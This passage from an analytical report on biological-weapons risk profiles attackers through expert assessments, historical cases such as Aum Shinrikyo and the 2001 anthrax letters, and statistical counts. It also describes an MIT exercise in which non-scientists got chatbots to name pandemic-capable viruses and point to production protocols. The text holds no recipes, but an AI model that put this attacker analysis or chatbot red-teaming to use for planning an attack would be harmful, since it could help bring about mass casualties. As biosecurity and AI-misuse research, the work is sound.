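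The two sides disagree on a factual question, which is how much expertise a biological weapon requires. Jia and colleagues maintain that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational skills, so a novice could do without most expert judgment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley maintains that a weapon requires many kinds of knowledge at every stage, so basic competence would only allow a novice to begin. Neither position can be right for every pathogen and every scale of attack. Jia and colleagues' position is the more worrying one for a single small attack with a known agent, and it gives a reason not to treat lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard. It doesn't establish that most novices would succeed, because someone capable of learning each step can still fail when a step goes wrong and they have nobody to ask.

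### The National Academies' ratings in 2018

The US Department of Defense had asked for a more systematic assessment, and a committee of 13 specialists produced the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). The report compared a range of possible misuses instead of judging the field as a whole. The committee rated its concern about each misuse from low to high on four factors: how usable the technology was, how well the result would work as a weapon, what the task required of the people attempting it, and how well society could prevent or respond to an attack.

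The third factor, "Requirements of Actors", describes the attacker. The committee examined three elements separately, then combined them into a single rating: access to expertise, access to resources such as money and equipment, and "organizational footprint", meaning the people and infrastructure involved. A task that demands a great deal of the attacker receives a *low* rating for concern. The table shows the results for four kinds of misuse, as the National Academies described them.

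| Misuse | Concern based on requirements of actors | Who could attempt it | Overall concern, relative to other misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-creating known viruses | Medium | For many viruses, an individual with relatively common laboratory skills and basic equipment | Highest group |
| Re-creating known bacteria | Low | Large multidisciplinary teams with substantial resources | Lower group |
| Making existing viruses more dangerous | Medium | People with excellent molecular biology skills and advanced knowledge | Moderate to high |
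| Making existing bacteria more dangerous | Medium | People with classical molecular biology expertise, to a degree that depends on the change | Highest group |

The difference between viruses and bacteria in the first two rows shows that "synthesising a pathogen" covers more than one task and more than one kind of attacker. Re-creating a known virus and making one more dangerous both have a combined rating of "Medium", although the first requires relatively common skills and the second requires excellent ones. The committee thought that the two tasks required similar resources and had a similar footprint. The combined rating doesn't show the difference in expertise, so someone who read only the ratings would assign both tasks to the same attacker.

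Re-creating known viruses joined the highest group mainly because the committee found the technology so usable. The committee's individual with common skills has learned to grow cells and purify viruses, so the finding doesn't extend to someone with no laboratory training. The committee added that, for some viruses, an actor with limited expertise or resources might have difficulty producing and testing a fully virulent version. It cited the J. Craig Venter Institute as an example of what was possible, since the institute had prepared a new influenza strain within three days of learning its sequence, but acknowledged that few others had the same expertise and resources. The conclusion lies somewhere between the two camps. It implies that a trained individual could do work that had recently required a leading laboratory, but it offers little support for the idea that a garage hobbyist of average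 intelligence could do the same.

The committee also recognised that an attacker's profile can change. A poor but resourceful novice might become an insider by enrolling in a graduate programme or taking a job at a biotechnology company. A lone individual might have more money than a group backed by a poor state. The committee did not consider what real adversaries wanted or could do, which would probably have required classified information. Its ratings therefore describe the kind of person a task requires, but not whether any such person intends harm.

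### Students, chatbots and one hour

The amateur attacker entered AI research through a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a course called "Safeguarding the Future". Soice, Rocha and colleagues described the exercise in 2023 in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* The worry about synthetic biology had been that untrained people would get cheap DNA and online protocols. Soice and colleagues asked what would happen once those people also had a chatbot to explain the protocols. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the study, and another of the paper's five authors were affiliated with SecureBio, whose scientists answered the tacit knowledge argument three years later.

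Non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and people with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, and could ask only 25 questions. The groups had an hour to seek help with planning and acquiring an agent that could cause a pandemic, and then reported their findings without doing any laboratory work.

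Together, the groups obtained the names of four potential pandemic viruses, an outline of how scientists produce such viruses, and references to published protocols. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have identified the same protocols. From this they concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible "even to people with little or no laboratory training" as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

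That conclusion goes well beyond what an hour of questions can show. Soice and colleagues wrote that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, which they attributed more to gaps in public knowledge about dangerous viruses than to any limit of the chatbots. They thought smallpox would certainly cause a pandemic if released but was out of reach of non-scientists, and that the other three viruses were unlikely to cause one even if released deliberately. The exercise also measured only whether students could find information, while the dispute over tacit knowledge concerns what people can do once they have it. Soice and colleagues noticed that the chatbots had omitted an important requirement for one of the viruses. Recognizing the omission took a specialist, which is the difficulty that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

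The exercise could not measure uplift either. Students could use search engines on their own devices, but no group used search engines alone, so there was no baseline for comparison. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risks, which gave them a better idea of what to ask than most beginners would have. They also worked in teams, and Soice and colleagues described them as "highly intelligent". With three groups and no detailed records of the conversations, nobody could say how often another group would get as far. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this, calling the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and explaining that they had published it because they found the results concerning enough to warrant action.

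The early study was reasonable as a warning, and it defined the amateur in the synthetic biology debate as someone researchers could recruit, a person without scientific training using a chatbot at a computer. Later trials added a comparison group with internet access only, and some had the novices do laboratory work.

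## Case histories of people who tried

The students in the Massachusetts classroom only had to imagine an attack. A small number of people have tried to carry one out, and courts, investigators and researchers have left fairly full accounts of who some of them were. Few of them closely resemble the participants in the AI misuse trials.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio and grew into an apocalyptic cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It had the most extensive biological weapons programme on record outside a government. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed senior members in prison, some of them on death row, and published their study in 2011. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarised the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

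The cult had well-educated members and plenty of money. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before starting doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor, and the chemist who led the work on the nerve agent sarin had a master's degree in chemistry. Righetti puts the cult's spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, out of a fortune of at least half a billion. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle committed the crimes. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for.

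After a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 elections, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered his followers to produce botulinum toxin. They made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid. It had no effect on test mice, or on a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but the cult sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the parliament. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which set the programme back by about two years.

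The cult turned to anthrax in 1992. The following year, members released tonnes of material from the roof of a building in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, which nobody tested until after the Tokyo subway attack in 1995. The material came from a vaccine strain, and it appears to have harmed no one. Danzig and his colleagues suspect that a contact at Endo's old university supplied the strain. Another attempt with botulinum toxin in 1993 also failed. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism had been a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

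The chemical programme did kill people, though it also had failures. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* describes three releases of sarin within about a year. In March 1994 the cult tried to assassinate the leader of a rival sect, but its equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the operators. That June, an attack in the town of Matsumoto killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 the cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500.

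Danzig attributed the difference partly to the kind of skill involved. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his view that an appropriately trained chemist could largely follow a recipe, while biology required "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Endo's background was in viruses, and Bleek notes that he lacked this tacit knowledge of bacteria, whereas the cult's chemist was working in his own field. Anyone judging only by their degrees would probably have ranked Endo above the chemist.

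It is less clear how much the failures prove about biological weapons in general. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, from 2001, took them as a sign that a mass-casualty attack may be far harder than people had alleged. Bleek agrees that it is harder than popularly imagined, and thinks that if the cult had solved one problem, several others would probably have defeated it. But he blames the failures as much on bungling as on inherent difficulty. The cult had a short attention span and little patience for technical problems, and some members were researching earthquake machines at the same time. The case is good evidence that money and degrees are not enough, but a more careful, better-run group with the same people and resources might have done better.

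Aum's size and budget fit the "well-resourced group" archetype better than any other. It also had about five years in which to fail, which few attackers get. Danzig's study, quoted in Fox News' *Study*, makes the general point, "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". The cult survived its mistakes mainly because nobody was looking for them.

### The Rajneeshee poisonings

Six years before Aum's first spraying, a group with far smaller ambitions made hundreds of people ill. Followers of the Indian mystic Rajneesh had founded a commune on a ranch in Oregon. According to the Oregon History Project, his lieutenant, Ma Anand Sheela, bought the 64,000-acre property in 1981. The group wanted to win seats on the county commission in November 1984 and planned to keep other voters at home by making them sick.

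That September, health officials began to receive reports of people falling ill after eating at two restaurants in the town of The Dalles (Torok, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997, *Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*). The attackers had contaminated salad bars with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. Nobody died, but *Disorder in the Court #6*, a George Washington University blog post, reports that 751 people were poisoned at ten restaurants and 45 of them went to hospital.

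About a dozen members took part in the plot. Ma Anand Puja, a nurse with a senior post in the commune's medical corporation, led the technical side with Sheela. Accounts differ on whether Sheela also had nursing training. No more than four people seem to have worked on the bacteria in the commune's medical laboratory, and some of them may not have known the purpose. At least eight people helped spread the bacteria. The commune was rich, but the poisoning can't have cost much, because the laboratory already existed and the bacteria came from a medical supply company of the kind any clinic uses.

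According to Food Safety News, the salad bar attack was a trial run for contaminating the town's water supply nearer to election day. The commune had brought in homeless people from around the country to vote for its candidates. When it became clear that they would not be allowed to vote, the leaders boycotted the election and dropped the second stage, so lack of skill was not what stopped them. It is unknown whether the second stage would have worked. Investigators at first blamed the outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and a congressman who accused the commune failed to persuade the local press. The investigation made headway only in September 1985, when Rajneesh fell out with Sheela and publicly accused her. Sheela and Puja later pleaded guilty.

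No archetype describes Puja well. As a nurse, she was not new to handling infectious material and had a lawful reason to buy it, but she was not an expert in microbiology. Her group made more people ill with bacteria than Aum did with tens of millions of dollars. The group could do this because it chose an easy organism and only needed its victims to stay at home for a few days, much as the terrorists in the nuclear debate could settle for a smaller explosion than an army would want.

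### The anthrax letters of 2001

Less than a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody began sending letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died.

After years of pursuing a different scientist, the FBI settled on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a doctorate who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. If that conclusion is right, he needed almost no money of his own, because his employer supplied the laboratory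 and the bacteria. Investigators pointed to unusual late hours he had worked there in the weeks before the mailings.

The FBI had asked the National Academies to review its laboratory work. The National Academies' announcement, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, reports that the committee judged the genetic link between the letters and a flask that Ivins kept to be weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The committee did not say that Ivins was innocent, and it did not weigh the other evidence, such as his working hours and emails. Some scientists and former colleagues still doubt his guilt.

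Even if Ivins was not the sender, the sender was probably an insider or had help from one, because the spores belonged to a strain that research laboratories held and preparing them took real skill. An insider is someone whose job gives lawful access to dangerous materials, facilities or knowledge. Ivins would fit the "expert" archetype under any definition, but he was dangerous because of his access to anthrax as well as his training. An equally talented biologist without that access would have faced the same problem that defeated Aum.

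The sender also does not seem to have tried to kill as many people as possible. In some of the letters, the sender told readers to take penicillin. Prosecutors suggested that Ivins feared for the future of his vaccine programme and wanted to show that the country needed it, a motive that few lists of terrorist aims would include.

### Al-Qaeda's two recruits

Al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons partly because Americans kept talking about them. Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon who became Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had noticed these weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer in Kabul. Asahara had heard similar warnings and decided afterwards that they were a trap. Neither man knew enough at the start to judge whether the warnings were true.

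Zawahiri looked for recruits trained in biology. The first was Abdur Rauf, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government laboratory, who travelled to Europe to attend scientific meetings and look for materials. The second was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in biological sciences from California State University in Sacramento, who had run a company testing blood and urine samples. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that Sufaat spent several months of 2001 trying to cultivate anthrax in a laboratory he had helped set up near Kandahar airport.

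Al-Qaeda at first set aside a few thousand dollars for the early chemical and biological work, though it could have spent far more. Righetti puts its annual income at about $30 million in today's money. The effort lasted about two years, until the American invasion of Afghanistan ended it in late 2001. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December when he came home. There is no public evidence that either man obtained a strain capable of causing disease.

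Outsiders still disagree about how close the group came. The presidential commission that reviewed American intelligence in 2005 thought the programme had been well organised and further along than analysts had believed before the war. Much of the evidence remains secret. The public evidence suggests that the group had a site, two trained people and patience, but had not yet managed the first step of obtaining the organism.

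Sufaat is closer than anyone else here to the "STEM graduate" of the risk models, but he had worked for years in a clinical laboratory and, more importantly, had an organisation that gave him a place to work and protected him from the police. Al-Qaeda also steered its scientists away from contagious agents, as Righetti notes, possibly because an epidemic would not spare the people it claimed to defend. A study of whether a graduate could start an epidemic is therefore testing a goal that al-Qaeda did not have.

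### Students, a technician, a state of sorts and two ricin cases

In 1972, police in Chicago charged two college students, aged 18 and 19, with plotting to poison the city's water supply. They had founded a small group, R.I.S.E., and originally hoped to kill most of humanity so that a few chosen survivors could start again. One of them had used a hospital laboratory to grow bacteria. People they had tried to recruit went to the FBI, and the two students fled to Cuba. Nobody was hurt, and the plot ended too early to tell whether they had the skill to carry it out. Of the cases here, these two are the closest in age and training to the college students who take part in many uplift trials, although they also had access to a hospital.

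In October 1996, twelve employees of a Dallas hospital laboratory became severely ill after eating pastries left in their break room. A colleague, a laboratory technician, had contaminated the pastries with bacteria from the hospital's own stock, which laboratory staff handled as part of their work. The technician acted alone and spent almost nothing. All twelve victims recovered, and a court sentenced the technician to 20 years in prison. Nothing in the case suggests that the technician wanted to harm strangers. The poisoning was more a crime than a terrorist attack, which may be why people who write about AI and bioterrorism seldom discuss it.

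The Cologne case of June 2018 comes closest to involving a true novice. German police arrested a Tunisian man who had made a small amount of the poison ricin in his flat and was planning to build a bomb with it. He had no known scientific training. He took advice online from contacts in the jihadist movement, and his wife helped him. A foreign intelligence service had noticed his purchases and alerted the Germans. Courts sentenced him to ten years in prison and his wife to eight. He succeeded at a task that many people would have thought beyond him, but ricin is a toxin and can't spread from person to person, so his success is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a virus.

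Islamic State, which held large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014, was closer to a government, with tax revenue, factories and the laboratories of the University of Mosul. It used chlorine and sulphur mustard in dozens of attacks. An American air strike in January 2015 killed one of its chemical weapons specialists, who had earlier worked in Saddam Hussein's programme. The following year, American forces captured another, a geologist from Iraq's industry ministry. He told *The Washington Post* that he had agreed when the group asked him to help produce mustard agent. Air strikes and the loss of territory ended the group's programme. Islamic State fits the category "well-resourced group", but the geologist's expertise was in a different field.

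In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad at a toll plaza. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) reports that he had a medical degree from China and was carrying illegal weapons and castor oil. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged him and two other men with conspiring to poison people in public places. It alleges that he turned his home into a laboratory for making ricin, under the direction of foreign handlers linked to Islamic State. Prosecutors also claim that he had come to the area to collect 100,000 rupees, a little over $1,000, according to Chavda (2026) in *અમદાવાદ*, a report for the newspaper *Gujarat Samachar*. A special court refused him bail in August 2026, when the case had not yet reached a verdict.

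The table compares the nine cases. The entries for the anthrax letters are based on the FBI's conclusion that Ivins sent them, and those for Gujarat are based on the prosecution's account.

| Case | Training | People and money | Time | Access | What stopped or limited it | Closest archetype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.I.S.E., 1972 | College students | Two leaders and a few recruits; little money | Months | A hospital laboratory | Recruits informed the FBI | Novice, but with laboratory access |
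| Rajneeshees, 1984 | A nurse | About a dozen, within a rich commune; low direct cost | Months | The commune's medical laboratory and supplier | Leaders dropped the larger attack when their election plan failed | None |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–95 | Doctoral studies in virology; a doctor; a chemist with a master's | About a dozen at the centre; roughly $60 million | About five years | Its own sites; a harmless strain, probably through a contact | Technical failure in biology; police raids after the subway attack | Well-resourced group |
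| Dallas hospital, 1996 | Laboratory technician | One; almost nothing | Unclear | Employer's stock | Investigation after the poisoning | Insider |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Doctorate in microbiology and decades of experience | One; almost nothing | Probably weeks | Employer's laboratory and stock | The sender stopped; the suspect died before trial | Expert and insider |
| Al-Qaeda, 1999–2001 | A microbiologist; a biology graduate with clinical laboratory experience | Two specialists; a few thousand dollars at first | About two years | A protected site, but no known virulent strain | Invasion of Afghanistan | STEM graduate and expert, backed by an organisation |
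| Islamic State, from 2014 | A weapons veteran; a geologist; others | An organisation governing territory | About three years | University laboratories and industrial chemicals | Air strikes and loss of territory | Well-resourced group |
| Cologne, 2018 | None known | A couple with online advisers; little money | Weeks or months | Ordinary purchases | A tip about the purchases | Novice |
| Gujarat, 2025 | Medical degree | Three accused, with foreign handlers; about $1,000 to be collected | Less than a year | Home laboratory | Arrest at a toll plaza | None |

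### People who are neither novices nor experts

Many of the people who did the technical work had some relevant training, but not what the job required. Endo knew about viruses but worked on bacteria. Islamic State's geologist was supposed to help make chemical weapons. The doctor in Gujarat had presumably learned how poisons affect the body, which is a different subject from producing them. The judge who refused him bail reasoned that a professional doctor could not have been unaware of how deadly ricin is. That is a fair inference, but his profession is poor evidence that he could make ricin.

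If an "expert" is somebody with a PhD in a relevant field, the evaluator has to decide whether virology is relevant to anthrax. Endo was an expert who failed if it is, and is grouped with beginners if it isn't, even though he could read the literature and run a laboratory. Someone like him might gain more from an AI system than a beginner or a specialist would. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that an untrained user can't tell a good answer from a bad one, but that applies less to a virologist asking about bacteria, who also has more to learn than a specialist. No case confirms this, because none of these people is known to have used such a system, but it is a reason to test people in neighbouring fields, whom a trial that recruits only beginners will miss.

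Technicians and health workers pose a slightly different problem because they may have practical skill but little theory. The chatbot users in the Massachusetts exercise could find protocols but had done no laboratory work, whereas a hospital technician handles live bacteria every working day but might struggle to plan anything beyond the routine. A technician has already spent the weeks or months that SecureBio's scientists allow for learning to run a protocol. In Righetti's model, which sorts people by degree, some technicians would count as STEM graduates and others as people with no relevant degree. Although Sufaat and such technicians gained their useful experience in the same setting, clinical laboratories, Amazon's trial would probably have excluded him for having completed a degree in the field and might have accepted a technician who had taken a course or two.

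Insiders can do without much of the skill used to define the archetypes. The Dallas technician took bacteria from the hospital's stock, and if the FBI was right, Ivins took his from the Army's. An AI system can't supply a sample, so it would have added little to either attack. Safeguards on AI would have done little to prevent them, and workplace controls would have mattered more. The nuclear regulators of 1976 explicitly included insiders in their specification, but a developer who asks only how much a model helps an attacker will tend to overlook insiders because they need so little help.

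Nine well-known cases can show that such attackers exist, but not how common they are.

### What cases from before AI can show

Eight of the nine cases happened before capable chatbots existed, so they can't show who would succeed with one. Righetti notes that many arguments about tacit knowledge rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that biology protocols have become simpler since. Some of the experts he cites think Aum might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been within its reach.

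The objection is strongest against success rates estimated from past cases, but those rates were never well founded. Of the nine cases, only Aum's biological programme clearly had time to fail for technical reasons. Informants, arrests, a war or a change of political plan ended most of the others, and some of the attackers did what they set out to do. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how many attackers would have overcome the technical problems if left alone, with or without AI.

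Even in Aum's case, it is hard to say what a chatbot would have changed. It might have told Endo that his material was probably harmless, but the cult had already learned this from tests on mice and went ahead anyway. Asahara's followers were often unwilling to act on bad news, so better advice might not have helped them.

The cases are more reliable as evidence about motives, recruitment and access. A nurse's authority to order supplies and a technician's key to the stock do not depend on what software is available, and neither does the risk that a recruit will talk. But AI could indirectly weaken the obstacles that stopped past attackers. R.I.S.E. fell apart because its founders needed other people, and a plotter who can ask an AI questions may need fewer accomplices. If AI sped up the work, the police would also have less time to notice the plot.

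Some of the later attackers already had human advisers giving the kind of help that people now worry AI will provide. The man in Cologne had advisers online, and the doctor in Gujarat allegedly had handlers abroad. Both were caught despite this help, but their advisers may have known little chemistry, and a good AI model might know much more. The Gujarat case is the only one from the period when such models were widely available. Rediff's account of the charges mentions the handlers but no AI system. This is weak evidence that the doctor did not use one, because prosecutors need not list every tool a defendant used.

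## What counts of many cases show

Several researchers have tried to collect every case in the public record to find out which kinds of attacker are common. Their counts cover hundreds of people and events but include the attacker's education in only a minority of cases.

### The main counts

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, surveyed biological cases for the US National Defense University and kept revising the survey until it covered the whole twentieth century. It includes anyone who used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent for political or criminal reasons. Carus investigated 269 alleged cases and confirmed 180 that did not involve a state. Of those, 137 were only threats or hoaxes, and in 33 the perpetrators acquired an agent.

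START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the main counts that cover chemical, radiological and nuclear cases as well as biological ones. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced START's database of incidents, which then held 517 events. Every event must have an ideological motive, but the database includes failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", which can be as slight as the discovery of a chemical weapons manual.

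A second START project, described in *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014), counted attackers instead of events. Its database included some criminals but left out hoaxers and most people who had poisoned a relative or close associate. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) extended both databases to June 2024.

| Count | Period | What qualifies | Size | Training or education known |
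|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | 1900–2000 | Use, acquisition, threat or interest; biological agents only; terrorists and criminals | 180 confirmed cases | 59 cases (33%) |
| Ackerman and colleagues | 1900–2013 | Pursuit or use of chemical or biological agents; all ideological and some criminal attackers | 215 identified attackers, with 426 named individuals | 74 individuals (17%) |
| Binder and Ackerman | 1990–2017 | Ideological CBRN attacks, attempts, plots and proto-plots | 517 events | None reported |
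| Binder, events | 1990–2024 | As in the row above | 593 events | None reported |
| Binder, individuals | 1932–2024 | Named people who used or tried to use CBRN weapons, for ideological or criminal reasons | 541 individuals | 148 individuals (27%) |

### Training

Of the 148 people in Binder's count whose education is known, 105 (71 per cent) had at least started university, and 54 of those had gone on to postgraduate study. Ackerman and colleagues had found almost the same share, 73 per cent, but the newer database includes theirs, so the two figures are not independent.

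The education of the other 393 people is unknown. If none of them went to university, the true share is 19 per cent, and if all of them did, it is 92 per cent. The lower end seems more likely, because journalists and prosecutors tend to mention a degree when an accused poisoner has one. Binder also concludes that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Among people whose field of study is known, medicine (including pharmacology) was the most common, and microbiology and chemical engineering were also prominent.

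Carus recorded expertise instead of schooling. The perpetrators had scientific or medical training in 23 cases, 16 of which involved a physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate. In 36 cases they appear to have had none, and in the other 121 there was too little evidence to judge. People without training acquired an agent in about six of the 36 cases and used one only once, when a prisoner injected a guard with HIV-infected blood. Many of these people only made threats and may never have tried to obtain an agent, so one in 36 is not a success rate.

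Untrained people have nevertheless killed. Binder found 12 individuals who each caused at least five deaths, 203 in total. All had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Binder does not say which agents they used, but in START's separate count of 71 criminal events, most attackers used chemicals, and every biological case involved a toxin. The 12 killers are therefore good evidence that a person can poison several people without much schooling, but little evidence about who could make a virus.

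### Group size and resources

Half of the attackers that Ackerman and colleagues identified acted alone, about a third were formal organisations and a tenth were small independent cells. In Binder's count of events, individuals account for 14 per cent and formal groups for 64 per cent. The two results are compatible because an organisation that attacks ten times appears once in a list of attackers but ten times in a list of events, and because the event database excludes ordinary criminals, who mostly work alone.

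Motive makes a large difference to how often people act alone. Of the 541 individuals in Binder's database, 184 acted alone. Of these, 136 were criminals, 21 had unknown motives, and 27 had a known ideological motive. Lone terrorists, who appear often in studies of AI misuse, are therefore a small part of the record.

Carus could establish how many people were involved in 65 cases. Of these, 43 involved one person, 19 involved two to four, and three involved more. The small groups generally had one member with technical skill, whom the others directed or supported. Ackerman and colleagues found a similar division of labour. Only a fifth of named individuals helped to produce a weapon, while about half took part in decisions or carried out the attack. One skilled member may be enough, so the average education of a group's members is a poor guide to its ability.

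None of these counts gives a breakdown of attackers' budgets, and the nearest substitute is data on how attackers got their materials. Among the biological attackers about whom Ackerman and colleagues were most confident, 45 per cent made the agent themselves or planned to, 13 per cent turned to a seller and 11 per cent turned to theft. No state had given any of them an agent. Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorists do, and that at least 43 per cent of the 284 recorded attacks took place during an insurgency. But insurgents have shown very little serious interest in biological weapons, so the best-resourced attackers in the record are mostly armed movements using chemicals in a war.

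### Engineers among violent Islamists

The education of violent extremists in general is better documented, though few of them sought CBRN weapons. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found some educational information for 284, of whom 196 had attended university. Of the 178 university attendees whose subject they knew, 78 (44 per cent) had studied engineering. About 18 per cent of male students in the same countries studied engineering.

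The apparent size of the excess depends on the comparison. The engineers' share was about 2.4 times the share expected among students, and the odds of a university-educated militant being an engineer were about 3.5 times as high as expected. Times Higher Education's *Engineers more likely to be violent extremists, book claims* (2016) gives a figure of 17 times, from a later book with a larger sample. That figure compares militants with the general population, so it also reflects how many of them had been to university. In a 2016 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Gambetta and Hertog reported that 93 of 207 university-educated militants in the Muslim world were engineers, against an expected 12 per cent, and 32 of 71 in the West, against 16 per cent.

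Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that terrorist groups contain so many engineers because they recruit them to build bombs. They told Good Authority, a political science website, that only 15 per cent of the engineers whose roles they could identify were bomb-makers, and that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to do technical work. The same excess of engineers appears in groups that grew up separately in North Africa, South East Asia, the Palestinian territories and the West, which counts against the idea that a few early members happened to be engineers and recruited their classmates.

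Gambetta and Hertog favour an explanation that combines frustrated ambition with temperament. Engineering attracts some of the most ambitious students in the Middle East, and from the 1970s many could not find the careers they had expected. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers easily found work, only 2 of the 20 militants whose field of study is known were engineers. They also argue that engineering, like radical Islamist and far-right movements, appeals to people who like order and clear answers. In a 1984 survey of male American academics, 46 per cent of engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 11 per cent of social scientists.

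Their case against recruitment for technical skill is fairly strong, but their case for temperament is weaker because it relies heavily on evidence about American professors. In a survey of 16 mostly Western countries, engineers were no more religious than other graduates, although somewhat more of them than expected were both religious and right-wing. The argument from Saudi Arabia is based on 20 people.

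For the "STEM graduate" archetype, the finding contradicts the reassuring idea that people with technical degrees do not join violent groups, but it does not show that those who join have useful skills. Only 7 of the 178 militants had studied science and 14 medicine, and an engineer may never have worked in a biology laboratory. Among people who pursued CBRN weapons, by contrast, medicine was the most common field. If groups do not recruit engineers for their skills, having many engineers is not a sign that a group plans a technically difficult attack. Militant engineers are also a tiny fraction of all engineers, so a risk modeller cannot use the finding to estimate how many STEM graduates would attempt an attack.

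### Three limits, with an example

Suppose that over several decades 10 trained people and 50 untrained people seriously attempt to make a biological weapon, and that five in each group succeed. The true success rate is 50 per cent for trained people and 10 per cent for untrained people. Now suppose that every success becomes public but only one failure in five does. The public record will contain five successes and one failure by trained people, and five successes and nine failures by untrained people. The apparent success rates will be 83 and 36 per cent, so the rate for untrained people will look more than three times as high as it is.

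Ackerman and colleagues warn about this kind of bias in their own data, where 60 per cent of the attackers they were most confident about had used an agent. Binder suspects that some people who carried out ordinary attacks had first considered a CBRN weapon and given up without anyone noticing. Attackers are known to have abandoned 32 plots, and in 12 of these cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. The data can also undercount successful attacks, because police publicise the plots they foil, while a poisoner whose victim seems to have died naturally may never enter the record. About 35 per cent of the individuals in Binder's database operated in the United States, probably because American courts release more information than courts elsewhere.

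A second limit is that nobody knows how many people could have tried. If the example's population contains 10,000 trained people and 10 million untrained ones, a trained person was 200 times as likely to make an attempt. If only 1 million of the untrained people had the time and money to try, the ratio falls to 20. The list of cases would be the same either way, so Righetti's model needs estimates of these populations from other sources.

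The third difficulty is that the numbers are small, so a few cases can change the result. In the example, trained people account for five of the ten successes. If two of the "untrained" successes turn out to be the work of laboratory technicians, the trained share rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The real figures are just as sensitive. Carus could judge expertise in only ten terrorist cases, four with training and six without. In START's event database, 22 of China's 24 events come from government reports about a single group in 1998. The attackers in the 2014 study injured more than 60 people each on average, but over 80 per cent of them injured fewer than five, and leaving out Aum Shinrikyo would cut the average by roughly two thirds.

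### Which archetypes the counts can test

The insider is the attacker type with the clearest support. Binder found that sophisticated biological efforts were extremely rare and occurred only in crimes involving insiders. Binder also found that insiders were relatively common in the criminal cases, but gave no percentage. Carus's physicians and microbiologists lend some support to the idea that an expert is the likely source of a biological attack. The 12 killers support the untrained poisoner with a personal grievance, an archetype that AI developers seldom use.

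The counts cannot show how many attackers were "STEM graduates", because they group together everyone with some undergraduate education, whatever the subject. Formal organisations are common in the record, but without budgets or staff numbers, the counts cannot show which of them were "well-resourced groups" either.

The "novice" is even harder to judge. None of the counts includes a known case of an untrained person making a pathogen and starting an outbreak with it. Novices may be unable to do it, or they may rarely try. If only five novices have ever tried, each with a one-in-five chance of success, the probability that all of them failed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If 100 have tried, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Having no recorded success is almost equally likely in both situations, although each novice in the first has 20 times the chance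 of succeeding.

If novices are capable but seldom try, an AI system that prompted more of them to try would be dangerous even if it taught them nothing. If many try and nearly all fail, the danger is a system that teaches them well. The two explanations also overlap. Righetti notes that experts commonly attribute the rarity of attempts partly to the difficulty of the task. To separate the explanations, researchers would need either a reliable count of serious failures, which secrecy makes unlikely, or a direct measurement of what novices can do.

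## How safety frameworks and laws describe the attacker

Measuring what novices can do requires first deciding who counts as a novice. AI developers define this in their safety frameworks, usually in about a dozen words, and some have revised their definitions several times since 2023. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have also written rules on AI misuse, but most of these don't describe the attacker's skill.

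### Six developers' thresholds

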